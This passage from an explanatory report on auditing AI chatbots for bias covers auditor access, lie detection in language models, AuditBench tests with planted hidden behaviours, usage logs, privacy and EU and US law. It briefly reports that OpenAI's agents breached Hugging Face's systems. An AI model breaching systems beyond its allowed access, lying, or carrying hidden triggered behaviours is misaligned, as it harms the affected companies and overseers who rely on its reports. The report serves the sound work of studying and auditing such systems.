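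Access mattered much more when the auditor had to tell whether a company had reported a model's real answer. An auditor who saw only final answers did no better than chance, however many queries they sent. Each kind of internal information raised the average score a little, and full access brought it to about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These gains assume that the company supplies genuine internal activity. The audited models were again small classifiers.

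The only test on language models measured lie detection in four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 answers but no access to internal layers scored 0.90 on average, and one with access to a single internal layer for 100 answers scored 0.92. With both the layer and the larger sample, the score was 0.98. On kinds of lies that were not in the auditor's training data, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access. A detector trained on examples of one bias might similarly fail on others.

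These results suggest that an auditor measuring a disparity under a known condition should first negotiate for more queries. An auditor who doubts the company's honesty needs internal information or a second source. None of these is guaranteed to reveal an unknown trigger. In the AuditBench tests with planted behaviours, for example, an agent that could alter the model's internal activity did worse than one limited to ordinary chat.

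Conditions on access can also limit what an audit finds. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Such an investigator sees things an outsider can't, but has less freedom to choose what to examine and publish.

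### What usage logs could show

A company's usage logs show what people actually ask and what the system told them. An auditor can't learn this from test queries, which show how the system would answer, or from the weights, which show how the model computes its output. In the housing example, an auditor could measure the gap on eviction questions by sending prompts, but would need logs to learn how common such questions are and how many are written in dialect. Logs could also show how many of the responses behind OpenAI's estimate of political bias were about politics. They would also record a long conversation in which a tenant never learned enough to ask about an appeal.

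Logs can't replace experiments, because people rarely send the same request twice with one cue changed. If speakers of a dialect receive shorter answers, they may have asked simpler questions. An auditor can combine the two methods by turning real requests from the logs into counterfactual pairs, as OpenAI did in its study of names.

Chat logs also may not record the user's race or other characteristics. A similar problem arises under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a yearly bias audit using data from a tool's actual use. As Cen and Alur explain, the auditor may not infer missing race or gender, so if few applicants state their race, even a large log may contain too few usable cases. Auditors may then use test data, but the rules give little guidance on how to create it.

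The company controls the logs, so an auditor who relies on them depends on a single source. The auditor could check the logs against conversations donated by users. Suppose the company had left out or altered its records of 5% of conversations. If 50 donated conversations were a random sample of all conversations, the chance of finding at least one mismatch would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families without expecting an auditor to read it. Deleting names isn't enough, because other details may identify someone, and deleting those details may also remove the cue that triggered the bias. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative in which auditors develop their tests on mock data and the company runs them on the real data. With chat logs, the company could then give the auditor only totals.

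Totals can still expose someone if a group is very small, so a company might withhold any figure based on fewer than 1,000 conversations. But a trigger that appears in one in 10,000 conversations would occur only about 100 times in a sample of a million, so the company would withhold the result. Stronger privacy protection therefore makes rare biases harder to find, unless the auditor can examine a much larger sample.

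### What the law gives auditors

European law comes closest to giving outsiders access to such records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 also lets approved researchers request data, including non-public data, to study systemic risks. These rules apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, which generally need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

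Chatbots do not fit neatly into the Act's categories. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and distributes it to the public, and a search engine as one that lets people search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot that only holds private conversations meets neither definition, but one that searches the web could count as a search engine. Researchers' rights therefore depend on whether the Commission designates a particular chatbot and which of its functions the designation covers.

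The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't give outsiders a general right to audit for bias. For the most capable models, companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules. But the code concentrates on four severe risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies also have to consider risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination.

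In the United States, the July 2025 order against "ideological agendas" in federal AI gives agencies some power as customers. It told officials to let vendors show compliance through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. In guidance that December, the White House budget office asked agencies to obtain basic documentation and give users a way to report outputs that break the rules. These measures could help an agency check a product it is buying, but they give outside researchers no access. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is no substitute because, as Goyal and colleagues note, it requires companies to report only critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly.

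Most outside auditors depend on a company's permission or on accounts that anyone can open. Automating a chat app may break its terms of service, and the company can close the accounts during an audit. Researchers can ask for an exemption, but a company that knows which accounts belong to the auditors can recognise their queries.
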